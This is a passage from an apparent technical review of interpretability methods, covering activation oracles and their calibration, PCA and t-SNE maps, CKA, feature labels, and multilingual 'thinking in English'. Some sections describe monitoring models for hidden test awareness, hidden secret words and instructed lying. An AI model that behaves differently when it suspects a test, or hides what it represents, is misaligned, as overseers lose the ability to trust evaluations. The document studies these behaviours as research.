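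*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) responds to these criticisms. Karvonen is a co-author, as is Nanda, who worked on the critical study. The paper attributes much of the poor performance on yes-or-no questions to the oracle's tendency to answer "No". On a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the original oracle was right only 50% of the time, but its AUC was 0.83. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 means guessing. The oracle tended to give "Yes" a higher score when it was the correct answer, but not high enough to output it.

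This is a good point about measurement, but it doesn't explain all of the earlier results. Jakkli and colleagues had already used AUC for their sycophancy test and got only 0.60, on a small set of examples from a larger model. The point also doesn't apply to the experiment with identical phrases, unless the scores behind those answers differed too.

Bauer and colleagues also retrained the oracles on new data. To make it, a language model split the target's written reasoning in two and asked questions about the second part that are hard to answer from the text of the first. The new data, activations from several layers, and other changes together raised the score on their own benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. They still describe the gain in capability as marginal, and say the main improvement is that answers are more specific and more often true.

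Bazzani and Mossing compared natural language autoencoders with a text-only condition. They asked Qwen3-8B for a blogger's age group, a book's period or an essay writer's native language, using 32 wordings. For almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate when it saw descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. This is evidence that verbalisers can bring out information that asking the model doesn't. Claude Opus 4.8 inferred all three much better from the text alone, so the information is also available there.

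The same worry affects a prominent use of these autoencoders, which is to detect when Claude suspects a test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated descriptions at 50 random positions in each Opus 4.6 transcript and flagged the transcript if any description referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten Claude never voiced a suspicion. They flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. But a verbaliser could produce the same contrast by recovering part of the prompt and recognising the benchmark itself, even if Claude suspected nothing. This could also explain why more realistic prompts tended to lower the rate.

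Steering avoids part of this problem. Adding a direction for "this is a test" to Claude's activations made the verbaliser's descriptions mention a test more often on all six evaluations tried, and subtracting it made them mention a test less often. This shows that the descriptions reflect the direction when it is present. It is weaker evidence about unsteered transcripts, where nobody knows whether Claude represents the situation as a test.

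### Oracles that learn not to report a word

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* that training an oracle on the model it will inspect can backfire. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play Taboo, each with one of five secret words (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book), and trained oracles on these copies and on the original model. Then they asked each oracle for the secret words.

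For models trained only on Taboo and willing to give hints, the results were:

| Oracle's training activations came from | Exact word | Exact word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| A model with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

The oracle trained on the "leaf" model was therefore especially bad at reporting "leaf", although it could still report other words. In a model with two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", each oracle tended to miss its own word and report the other. The effect was smaller for models trained to refuse questions about the secret, on which all the oracles did worse.

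The failing oracles still encoded the word. A probe on their layer-33 activations identified it far more often than the 20% expected by chance, but the logit lens ranked it poorly at the same layer. When the researchers removed the fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23 of the oracle, the word's probability recovered. Something in those layers evidently stops the oracle from using the information in its answer.

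The oracles all had the same training questions and the same starting model, so they couldn't have inherited the Taboo model's tendency to avoid the word. More likely, "leaf" was present in every training activation but never helped answer a question, so the oracle learned to ignore it. If so, an auditor should prefer an oracle trained on the model as it was before the suspect fine-tuning. That may be impossible if the developer never released the earlier version, or if the behaviour dates from the original training.

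The experiment covers only one model and five planted words. The 94% is unusually high, probably because training only on Taboo leaves an easily readable trace. To avoid this, Karvonen and colleagues used a training mix that was 90% ordinary conversation, and their oracles found the word only 21% of the time, though in a different model.

### How far to trust an oracle's confidence

An oracle that is sometimes wrong would still be useful if one could tell when. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways to estimate this on the secret-word game, using four oracles and 6,000 samples for each method and oracle:

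- *Answer probability*: the probability that the oracle gave to the word it wrote.
- *Agreement*: how often the most common answer appears among 20 random attempts.
- *Stated confidence*: a number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes when asked.
- *Confidence labels*: the probabilities of five fixed phrases, from "very low" to "very high".
- *Forced choice*: the probability of each of the 20 possible secret words, scored directly and scaled to sum to one.

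The table gives accuracy for free answers and forced choice, followed by the AUC of three methods, which here measures how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones:

| Oracle | Accuracy, free answer | Accuracy, forced choice | AUC, stated | AUC, agreement | AUC, forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
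| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The confidence number an oracle states is useless for telling whether its answer is right. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle gave higher numbers on average when it was wrong. Scoring the five labels worked better, even though the question is the same, because the useful information is in how the probability is spread across the labels, not in which label is most likely.

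Most wrong free answers included none of the 20 words. They were either empty or something like "secret" or "password". On those samples, the oracle picked the right word between a third and half of the time under forced choice. An oracle's failure to mention something is therefore weak evidence that the activation doesn't contain it. Accuracy also depends on the layer. On Qwen3.6-27B, it was 6% with activations from halfway through the model and 41% with activations from three quarters of the way through.

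Forced choice requires a list of possible answers, which someone looking for an unknown hidden goal doesn't have. Without such a list, agreement between repeated answers is the most reliable of the five guides. Bauer and colleagues had used it as a filter, keeping only answers that at least 8 of 10 attempts agreed on. This left 19% of the cases, but 94% of those were right, compared with 47% without the filter. Both studies checked this on secret words the researchers had planted. An oracle can also repeat the same mistake, and Bersia and Gaintseva found that their oracles often remained confident when they failed to report the word they had learned to ignore.

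## Maps of activations: projections to two dimensions and similarity scores

Lenses and verbalisers describe one activation at a time. To compare hundreds of activations, researchers often plot each one as a point on a two-dimensional map, coloured by some property of the text, such as whether a claim is true. Reducing an activation's thousands of numbers to two coordinates loses most of the information, and the methods differ in what they keep.

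### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions along which the activations vary most. Suppose a model's activations have only three numbers, and someone records them for eight prompts:

| | Geography, statement | Geography, question | Chemistry, statement | Chemistry, question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True claim | (16, 7, 4) | (16, 3, 4) | (4, 7, 4) | (4, 3, 4) |
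| False claim | (16, 7, 2) | (16, 3, 2) | (4, 7, 2) | (4, 3, 2) |

PCA then takes three steps:

1. *Centre.* Subtract the average activation, (10, 5, 3), from each. The first one becomes (6, 2, 1).
2. *Find the directions of greatest variance.* The variance along a direction v of length one is the average of (v·h)² over the centred activations. The first principal component, PC1, is the direction that makes this largest. PC2 is the best direction perpendicular to PC1, and so on. In this example they are simply the three axes, with variances of 36, 4 and 1.
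3. *Project.* The inner products of each activation with PC1 and PC2 give its place on the map. The first activation lands at (6, 2).

The map keeps (36 + 4)/41 = 98% of the variance, but the false claim in the same column also lands at (6, 2), so the true and false claims coincide. Checking whether the third number is above 3 would separate them without error, but PCA dropped that number because it accounts for only 2% of the variance.

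Real truth directions can account for almost as little of the variance. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) measured one at layer 25 on nine tasks. It accounted for 7.5% on average, but only about 1% or less on five of them. An ordinary PCA map could easily omit such a direction. If two groups overlap on a map, a probe trained on the full activations and tested on unseen prompts can show whether the layer distinguishes them.

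### t-SNE and UMAP

Two other popular methods, t-SNE and UMAP, try to keep neighbours together instead of preserving variance. t-SNE first converts the distances between activations into probabilities:

p(j|i) = exp(−‖h_i − h_j‖² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−‖h_i − h_k‖² / 2σ_i²)

The sum runs over every activation except i. The method adjusts the width σ_i so that each activation has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. This number, called the perplexity, is usually set between 5 and 50. The method then computes similar probabilities from the positions on the map, and moves the points to minimise the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities.

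This divergence heavily penalises a map for separating close neighbours, but only lightly for placing distant activations side by side. The map therefore tends to preserve local neighbourhoods, while the distances between clusters mean little. Cluster sizes are also unreliable, because σ_i is smaller in dense regions, so a tight cluster and a loose one can look equally large.

UMAP links each activation to its nearest neighbours, then arranges the network so that linked points attract each other and others repel. The user chooses the number of neighbours and how tightly points can pack. UMAP distorts distances and densities in much the same way, and neither method's axes have a meaning or correspond to a share of the variance.

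Neither would help with the eight prompts. Each true claim's nearest neighbour is the false claim in the same column, at a distance of 2, so a map that preserves neighbours would put the two side by side.

The settings can also create patterns. At a low perplexity, t-SNE can break featureless noise into clumps, and a different random start can rearrange the clusters. Anyone using these maps should rerun them with several settings and random starts, and try the same settings on random points. It also helps to count how many of each activation's ten nearest neighbours in the full space remain among its ten nearest on the map.

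If the map for each layer is fitted separately, a cluster can jump from left to right between layers without a corresponding change in the activations. Even in PCA, the sign of a component is arbitrary, and the first component (PC1) can represent different things at different layers.

### Two sets of maps across the layers

Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, drew PCA maps for all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B as it judged factual statements true or false, either honestly or when instructed to lie. For each condition they computed a truth direction, the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. The two directions are roughly parallel in the first layers, perpendicular in the middle layers and nearly opposite by the last.

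To measure this they used cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. They computed it on the full activations, so the result doesn't depend on what the maps leave out. Their rotation score is the largest drop in cosine from any layer in the first half of the model to any layer in the second half.

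The largest of many differences tends to be positive even for noise, so Yang and colleagues also shuffled the labels (such as true and false) 10,000 times and recomputed the score. They did this for lying and three other tasks:

| Task | Average rotation score | p-value against shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Lying when told to | 1.45 | below 0.0001 |
| Describing a scene from another person's viewpoint | 1.40 | below 0.0001 |
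| Agreeing with a user's wrong opinion | 1.16 | 0.63 |
| Hallucination, intended as a control without rotation | 0.88 | 0.0003 |

The paper describes rotation in the first three tasks. The evidence is good for lying and changes of viewpoint, but much weaker for sycophancy, where shuffled labels typically give scores just as high as the real ones. The hallucination result is also questionable because the control passed the test.

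In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) tested Gemma 3 4B on 85 prompts built from 17 philosophical cases, such as "This sentence is false", with rewordings and a coherent control for each. The first two components, which the maps plot, held 59.5% of the variance at layer 0 and 94.3% at layer 12, then 74.4% at layer 18 and 52.4% at layer 33. Coherent statements, contradictions, paradoxes and open questions never formed four separate clusters. A linear probe at layer 18 could still distinguish coherent statements from the rest on cases it hadn't been trained on, with a balanced accuracy of 0.79 (chance is 0.5).

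The layer 12 map captures the largest share of variance of the four, but it is probably the least informative, because it shows little more than which activation vectors are long. PC1 alone carried 92.2% of the variance, and its correlation with activation length was 0.99995. When Lee scaled every activation to length one, PC1's share fell to 26.1%.

Curved patterns need similar caution. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes a curved arrangement of time horizons and reports that PC1 explains 44–71% of the variance at key positions and PC2 16–30%. It also notes that projecting 2,560 dimensions onto a flat plot can distort shapes.

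### A few enormous values

The long vectors at layer 12 are an example of a common problem, which is that a few coordinates with huge values can dominate both variance and cosine similarity. For instance, the vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9999, but removing the first coordinate reduces the similarity to 0.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured how much each coordinate contributes to cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is a sum over coordinates, so coordinate i contributes u_i v_i / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) to the similarity of vectors u and v. They averaged these contributions over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In two late layers of XLNet, an older language model, one coordinate out of 768 accounted for more than 99% of the average similarity. In the final layer, the top coordinate had a mean of 180, while the others averaged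 about −0.08.

Removing that one coordinate almost completely changed which pairs of tokens counted as similar. The new similarities explained only 3% of the variance in the old ones. In GPT-2's final layer, the similarities explained 23% of the original variance after three coordinates were removed. When the researchers set coordinates to zero inside the models, the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity were not the ones that most affected the output.

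Their remedy is to standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Cosine similarity then agreed better with people's judgements of which words are alike. If a map or a score changes greatly after standardisation, it mostly reflected a few coordinates.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) examines newer models, where the largest values often occur at only a few token positions. In Pythia-160M, the first principal component explains 5% of the variance at the embedding, 59% at layer 2, over 90% from layer 3 to layer 7, and 6% after the final normalisation. A row of PCA maps, one per layer, would therefore seem to show the activations collapsing onto a line and spreading out again. In untrained copies of the model, the component's share stays at about 4–5% throughout.

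Leaving out the first token of each text is an easy check, but it doesn't work for every model:

| Model | PC1's share, all positions | PC1's share, first position left out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 3% |
| Pythia-160M | 92% | 88% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

For models like Qwen, one can remove PC1 from the activations and redraw the map. This seems to lose little information about the text's topic. On four text-classification tasks, probes on Qwen's full activations averaged 86.2%, compared with 86.3% without PC1 and 38.7% with PC1 alone.

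The model's predictions do depend on PC1, however. When Delisle and Tan replaced its value with the overall average during a run, Llama-3.1-8B's prediction loss rose from 2.60 to 4.61. Using the average for each token position brought the loss back to 2.60. Llama's predictions evidently depend on the large values being in the right places, but hardly on how those values differ between texts. In Qwen, using the average for each position reversed only part of the increase in loss.

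### Clusters with the wrong caption

Even a map with no outliers can have a misleading caption. Suppose the eight-prompt dataset had included only the true claims about geography and the false claims about chemistry. The map would show two clusters about 12 units apart, and a researcher would probably label them "true" and "false". But the difference between the group averages is (12, 0, 2), which is almost entirely a difference in topic. A classifier based on that direction would get all four included prompts right and all four omitted prompts wrong.

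Shuffling the labels wouldn't reveal this, because topic is a real pattern and a classifier that relies on it would easily outperform one trained on random labels. The test has to use held-out prompts for which the suspected confound would predict the wrong label, such as true claims about chemistry. Shuffled labels are useful for detecting overfitting. With 85 prompts and 2,560 dimensions, a linear classifier can fit almost any labelling of its training data, so high training accuracy is not evidence that it has found a real pattern.

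Lee kept each philosophical case, its rewordings and its control together in either the training set or the test set. Classifiers given only the prompt's length, or its words and letter sequences, reached at most 0.54. Shuffling labels within each case gave a p-value of 0.018 after correction for testing 35 depths. Lee acknowledges that a confound remains, because every coherent prompt was a specially written control and the probe may have learned something else that sets the controls apart.

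Yang and colleagues also trained a classifier to distinguish honest answers, successful lies and failed attempts to lie by their paths through the layers. It was right 90% of the time on new statements and 77% on unseen system prompts, where chance is 33%. They conclude that it doesn't rely merely on the prompt's wording. But the honest condition always used the same system prompt. A classifier that recognised this prompt and guessed between the other two classes would score about 67% if all three were equally common, so the 77% is weaker evidence than the comparison with chance suggests.

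### Comparing the same layer of two models

Two models may use different coordinates for the same content, so comparing their activations number by number makes little sense. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced, compares how each model relates the texts to one another. Researchers use it on networks trained from different starting points, and also on models before and after unlearning, as Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) do in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*. The usual, linear version works as follows:

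1. Run the same n texts through both models. Put the activations from the chosen layer into the rows of two matrices, X and Y, and subtract each column's average.
2. Compute K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. Each is an n × n table containing the inner product of every pair of texts.
3. Compare the two tables:

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²)

The score is the cosine similarity of the two tables, each treated as one long vector, and runs from 0 to 1. Rotating all the activations or rescaling them by the same factor doesn't change it, so two models that differ only in the order of two coordinates still score 1.

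The eight prompts show that CKA can miss a loss of information. Suppose the second model is identical to the first except that its third number is always 3, so it no longer distinguishes true from false at this layer. CKA is still 0.9996, because truth accounted for so little of the variance. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work showing the same effect in real networks, where removing low-variance components made probes much less accurate but hardly changed CKA.

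CKA can also fall when nothing useful has changed. If we add a fourth number to every activation that no later layer uses, and make it enormous for one of the eight prompts in the second model, the output stays the same but CKA falls from 1 towards 0.16. Davari and colleagues prove more generally that moving a single point among many thousands can bring CKA close to zero. They also show how to raise or lower CKA without substantially changing what a network does. Recomputing CKA without the longest activations shows whether a few of them are responsible for the score.

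Two models can get a high score even if they have nothing in common. For two unrelated sets of n random Gaussian vectors with d dimensions, linear CKA is roughly d/(n + d), which is 0.97 for 85 texts and 2,560 dimensions. Real activations vary mainly along fewer directions, which usually lowers this baseline by an unknown amount. Recomputing CKA after shuffling the order of one model's texts gives the baseline for the data at hand.

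Finding out whether the models differ in what they can do requires a functional test. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) checks similarity scores against differences in probe accuracy. Model stitching, another option, joins the early layers of one model to the later layers of another through a trained map and measures how well the combination works. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) found that CKA and stitching can disagree considerably on image models. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes a benchmark that compared more than 20 similarity scores with differences in models' outputs. None was consistently the best, so choosing a different score doesn't avoid the problem.

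## What the readings have shown about features and stages of computation

The output matrix can decode activations, which change with every text, and it can also decode the many directions inside a model that are fixed. Decoding a fixed direction gives a label for a part of the model rather than a readout for one prompt. Researchers have used these labels to work out what individual features do, and have used readouts to argue that computation passes through recognisable stages.

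### Word labels for neurons and features

An MLP's update is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one for each neuron:

MLP(h) = Σ m_i(h) · v_i

Here m_i(h) is how strongly neuron i responds to the activation h, and the value vector v_i is what the neuron adds to the residual stream. The product W_U · v_i gives each token a score, and the highest-scoring tokens are the ones the neuron promotes. Geva, Schuster and colleagues decoded value vectors this way in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2021). They compared each neuron's top token with the next token of the text that activated the neuron most strongly. In the upper layers, the two matched far more often than chance, though only in a few per cent of cases.

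Because single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, many researchers now label the features of a sparse autoencoder instead. This is a small network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

a = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec a + b_dec

The function σ sets most entries of a to zero. Each remaining entry is the strength of one feature, and the matching column d_i of W_dec is that feature's direction. The tokens with the highest scores in W_U · norm(d_i) are the feature's word label.

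A second way to label a feature is to collect the texts that activate it most. The two labels can disagree, since one describes what the feature adds to the output and the other what it responds to. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured both sides for 100 random features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models. They took the top 20 tokens of each word label and computed two scores:

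- *Input score*: among the tokens that activate the feature most, the fraction that appear in its label.
- *Output score*: how far the label's words rise in the model's prediction when the feature is strongly amplified on the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

The output score is the change in (1 − r/|V|) · p, where r and p are the rank and probability of the label's highest-ranked token and |V| is the vocabulary size. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, they tended to have low input scores and high output scores, and few features scored highly on both.

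One feature at layer 8 has a label made up of variants of "primary", an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature at layer 22, whose label includes variants of "hair", has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. When they amplified it by a suitable amount, the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

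The word label works for "hair" and misleads for "primary" because it comes from the output matrix. It predicts output by listing the words a direction would promote if no later layer changed anything. This prediction fails for "primary" because the later layers evidently use that direction as information about the input. The label happens to name the word that triggers the feature, but a reader can only learn this from the activating texts. A feature that responded to sarcasm would probably score near zero on both measures, and many middle-layer features may score near zero for the same reason.

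The output score has weaknesses too. Near the end of the model, adding a large multiple of d_i to the stream makes the words in the feature's label more likely by simple arithmetic, whatever the feature does at its usual strength, so part of the trend across layers comes from the method itself. A feature can also score well for the wrong reason. Amplifying a feature with "contact" at the top of its label made the model write "lenses", a word further down the same label, apparently because the model was continuing from "contact", as it had from "primary".

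Choosing features by output score helps to steer a model towards a chosen concept. On AxBench, a benchmark where a language model judges the steered text, features with an output score of at least 0.1 averaged 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.293 for all features. At layer 31 the averages were 0.470 and 0.387. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but they compare their results with AxBench's published scores of 0.191 and 0.140, which their own rerun without feature selection had already beaten. Simply asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07.

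### Features in networks that have learned nothing

Labels based on activating texts need a different check. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers with random weights. A language model automatically described each feature from its activating texts, and the feature was scored by how well the description predicted where it was active. Features from the random transformers scored about as well as those from trained ones.

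A random network still gives the same token the same embedding every time, so its activations contain plenty of information about the words in the text. A sparse autoencoder can then find a feature that responds to "dog", and describing it that way will be correct. But the feature reflects the structure of the text, not anything the network has learned.

The result shows that a neat description of what activates a feature is only evidence that the described property can be decoded from the network's activations. It doesn't show that the features of trained models are meaningless, but a claim about what training has produced needs a baseline from the same autoencoder applied to a copy of the network with random weights. Coherent labels based on the words a feature promotes are somewhat harder to get by accident. If the embedding and output matrices are random too, "hair", "Hair" and "hairs"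 have unrelated rows, so there is no reason for one direction to promote all three.

### Naming image patches by similar text

Instead of using the output matrix at all, one can compare an activation with other activations whose text is known. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, did this for models that accept images. Such a model cuts the image into patches and converts each patch into a vector, called a visual token, which enters the language model in the place of a word embedding. LatentLens names these visual tokens as follows:

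1. Run about three million short image descriptions through the language model and store up to 20 activations for each vocabulary token, at each of eight layers.
2. Take a visual token's activation at some layer and find the five stored activations with the highest cosine similarity, whichever layer they come from.
3. Show the words they belong to, with the surrounding phrase.

For a patch on a church tower, for example, LatentLens returns "clocks" from the phrase "large tower with clocks". GPT-5 then judged whether any of the five words returned for a patch related to that patch or to the rest of the image. Averaged over 15 models and all the layers studied, GPT-5 accepted 68% of visual tokens with LatentLens, 32% when the candidates were rows of the embedding matrix, and 24% with the logit lens. On four models tested separately, a tuned lens was slightly better than the logit lens on one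 and worse on the other three. GPT-5 agreed with the researchers' annotations in 84% of 1,020 cases.

Some of the gap arises because the logit lens shows what might come next rather than what the patch contains. On a patch containing the printed word "couch", LatentLens gave "couch", while the logit lens gave "es" and "potato", which are reasonable continuations.

The test is also fairly easy to pass, since one loosely related word out of five is enough. When Krojer and colleagues had trained the part that converts patches into vectors for only 100 steps, 12% of visual tokens passed, compared with 71% at the end of training. When they trained it only to answer whether an object was at the top or bottom of the image, about 38% still passed, and the accepted words were generic, such as "background" and "outside". The 68% should be compared with this 38% as well as with zero.

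In November 2026 the researchers added a correction. The scores of three widely used models had dropped sharply at some layers because a few stored activations were the nearest neighbours of most visual tokens, regardless of the image. Standardising each coordinate, as Timkey and van Schijndel proposed for cosine similarity, fixed this problem and kept the scores at roughly 50–80% across all layers.

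The paper's reviewers disagreed about whether the method needed to show more. According to Krojer and colleagues, one reviewer required evidence that the five neighbours influence the model's behaviour. The researchers concede that they don't know whether they do. They tried setting about 30% of the visual tokens to zero, either interpretable or uninterpretable ones, to see which mattered more for captions. They left out the results as too preliminary because some models behaved strangely. They argue that a paper can reasonably establish a pattern across many models and leave its effect on behaviour to later work, as long as it claims little about that effect.

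This is a reasonable way to divide up the work, but it means the labels are evidence of what one can decode from a visual token, and at most suggestive about what the model uses. The paper contains a sign that the two can differ. Models with one of the three image encoders wrote much worse captions (4.4 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for the others), yet their visual tokens were about as interpretable.

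Deleting visual tokens answers only part of the reviewer's question. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* reports that removing an object's tokens from the model LLaVA reduced its accuracy at identifying the object by more than 70%. Fan, Tong and colleagues, in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, found that only about 60% of visual tokens carry meaningful information and that removing the rest does no harm. So models depend on particular visual tokens, but the neighbours' words could still misdescribe what those tokens contribute. A better test, which Krojer and colleagues also suggest, would be to push a visual token towards a different neighbour and see whether the caption changes to match.

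### Do multilingual models pass through English?

Researchers have claimed that the readings show models guessing common words in early layers, though these guesses may come from the tuned lens itself. They have also claimed that the readings show intermediate steps in reasoning, and a later section describes tests of this claim by intervention. Several groups have studied the claim that models work in English on the way to an answer in another language.

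*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) made the idea prominent. It applied the logit lens to Llama 2 models on short tasks with a single-token answer, such as translating a French word into Chinese. In the middle layers the most probable token was often the English word, though the task involved no English, and the Chinese word became the most probable only near the end. Wendler and colleagues proposed that the middle layers represent concepts in a form that belongs to no language but lies closer to English words in the output space. They did not conclude that the model translates into English.

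Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, studied free writing instead of one-word answers. They had four models write 720 sentences each from prompts in five languages. For each word in a language other than English, GPT-4o received the words that the logit lens had shown and rated the closest English one from 1 to 5. A rating of 4 (a close synonym) or 5 (an exact translation) counted as passing through English. The models differed considerably, for example on Mandarin:

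| Model | Main languages in training | Mandarin words with an English equivalent in the readout |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 71% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 5 | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 55% |
| Aya-23-35B | 23 | 41% |

Whether a word appeared first in English also depended on its part of speech. Nouns and verbs often did in all the models, but prepositions, articles and conjunctions rarely did in Llama and Aya. As Llama continued a French sentence about a boat, for example, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in the middle layers before "eau", "lac" and "soleil", but "du" and "le" had no English stage. When a word is spelled the same in both languages, it is impossible to tell whether it had one. Schut and colleagues mark these words separately in their plots, though one of their main illustrations, the Dutch word "fruit", is such a case.

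They also steered the models towards topics such as animals, using directions computed from sentences in each language. English directions worked best overall, even when the prompt and the desired output were in another language. Schut and colleagues take this as evidence against a universal concept space, in which directions from all languages should work about equally well.

A model trained on a more even mixture of languages might use several of them in its middle layers. In *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025) tested this with 54 word-translation tasks. At each layer, they added up the logit lens's probabilities for the correct word and its synonyms in each of 13 languages. When translating from English to Chinese, Llama 3.1-8B showed English until the last layers. Aya-23-8B also showed mostly English, but with some Japanese between layers 20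 and 27. A version of Llama 2 adapted to Chinese showed Chinese through most of its layers. Across all the tasks, the paper reports significant differences between Aya and Llama for eight of the 13 languages, though it names only seven.

English-to-Chinese translation is a poor example for this question because English is the source language, so an English word in the middle layers may be left over from the prompt. The Japanese readings are also uncertain, since Japanese and Chinese share many characters, and Trinley and colleagues acknowledge that some overlap probably remains in their word lists. The best evidence that Aya differs from Llama is therefore the comparison over all 54 tasks. In that comparison, English was still significantly more probable than the other languages.

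### Latin letters on the way to other scripts

Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026), in *The Latin Substrate*, found a similar pattern in writing systems. They asked models to write Malayalam words in five other non-Latin scripts and used the logit lens on the last ten layers. When Llama-2-13B wrote the Malayalam word for "tiger" in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, the Latin fragments "ka", "adu" and "va" appeared before the Devanagari characters. Across about 130 words, they measured the share of writing steps at which a Latin-script piece of the word had a probability above 0.1. Such pieces appeared in the upper layers for all five scripts and in all five models.

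They describe this readout as a sign of decodability, not causal evidence, and they added two interventions that don't rely on the lens. The first used 900 Hindi and Arabic sentences, each written in both its native script and Latin letters. Adding the average difference between the two versions to the activations at every layer switched the output's script and mostly preserved its meaning.

In the second intervention, Gurgurov and colleagues looked for the attention heads that control the choice of script. On Hindi prompts in Latin letters, they replaced the outputs of five late heads in Llama-3.1-8B with those from the same prompts in Devanagari. When they did this at every step, all 70 answers switched to Devanagari. Replacing the outputs of five random heads never had this effect. The reverse replacement, from Devanagari to Latin, worked 77% of the time. When they set ten such heads to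 zero on prompts in a native script, 20% of the answers were in Latin letters, but the same deletion never switched an answer from Latin letters to a native script.

These experiments show that a few components push the model towards non-Latin scripts and that it sometimes uses Latin script without them. They don't show that the model goes through a Latin spelling before it writes a word in Devanagari. To test that, one would have to delete the directions for "ka", "adu" and "va" in the layers where they appear and see whether the Devanagari spelling gets worse.

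### Could the English come from the output matrix?

Slightly longer rows in W_U could put English words at the top of the logit lens's list even if the activation has nothing to do with English. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation stands for the concept of a lake, and the second for the language, with positive values for French and negative ones for English. The row for "lac" is (1, 1), and the row for "lake" is 10% longer, at (1.1, −1.1). A middle-layer activation of (2, 0) represents a lake and no language. The scores are

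lake: 1.1 × 2 = 2.2

lac: 1 × 2 = 2

so the lens shows "lake". If later layers add (0, 1) to select French, the scores become 1.1 and 3, and the model writes "lac". The grid shows English followed by French, although no activation contained any English. A general preference for frequent tokens could have the same effect, because English dominates most training data. (The Llama, Gemma and Mixtral models have no constant β in their normalisation, so here the preference would have to come from elsewhere, such as the rows.)

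This objection doesn't explain why "lake" appears before "lac" and "sun" before "soleil". A bias towards English on its own would produce the same few words whatever the concept. The middle layers must therefore contain information about the particular concept, in a form that matches the rows for English words. This part of the finding still holds, and it is close to what Wendler and colleagues originally proposed.

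The difference between kinds of words is also hard to explain by token frequency alone. If English tokens had an advantage because they are frequent, "the" and "and" should benefit most, yet in Llama and Aya such words rarely appeared before their French or German equivalents. But a bias may determine the language only when the activation represents a concept independently of any language, and the model may not represent words like "du" this way.

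The lens can show only single tokens, which could also favour English. None of the 64 Mandarin words that Schut and colleagues checked is a single token in Mixtral's vocabulary, so the lens can't show any of them whole. But word splitting can't be the whole explanation, because 50 of the 64 are single tokens in Gemma, and Gemma's readouts contained English equivalents slightly more often than Mixtral's.

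The differences between models are harder to interpret. A model trained on more languages may represent concepts in a less English way, but its output matrix was also trained on a more even mixture of words, and either could explain the differences. The Chinese version of Llama has the same problem because its developers added 20,000 tokens to its vocabulary. Comparing English and non-English words whose rows in that matrix have equal length would help separate the two explanations.

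The steering results don't depend on reading activations through W_U, so the objection doesn't apply to them. But a direction computed from English sentences may work better just because it is a more accurate estimate of a shared concept, since the models are best at English and split its words into fewer pieces. Even in a universal space, directions from all languages should work equally well only if researchers can estimate them equally well.

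Another experiment by Schut and colleagues supports something like the two coordinates of the toy example. They blended activations from "The capital of Canada is" with those from its equivalents in other languages. This mainly changed the output language, while accuracy generally stayed between the levels for the two original languages. We would expect this if the activation were roughly the sum of a part for Ottawa and a part for the language. The models tended to answer in English, which suggests that English is a default but not that the fact is stored in English.

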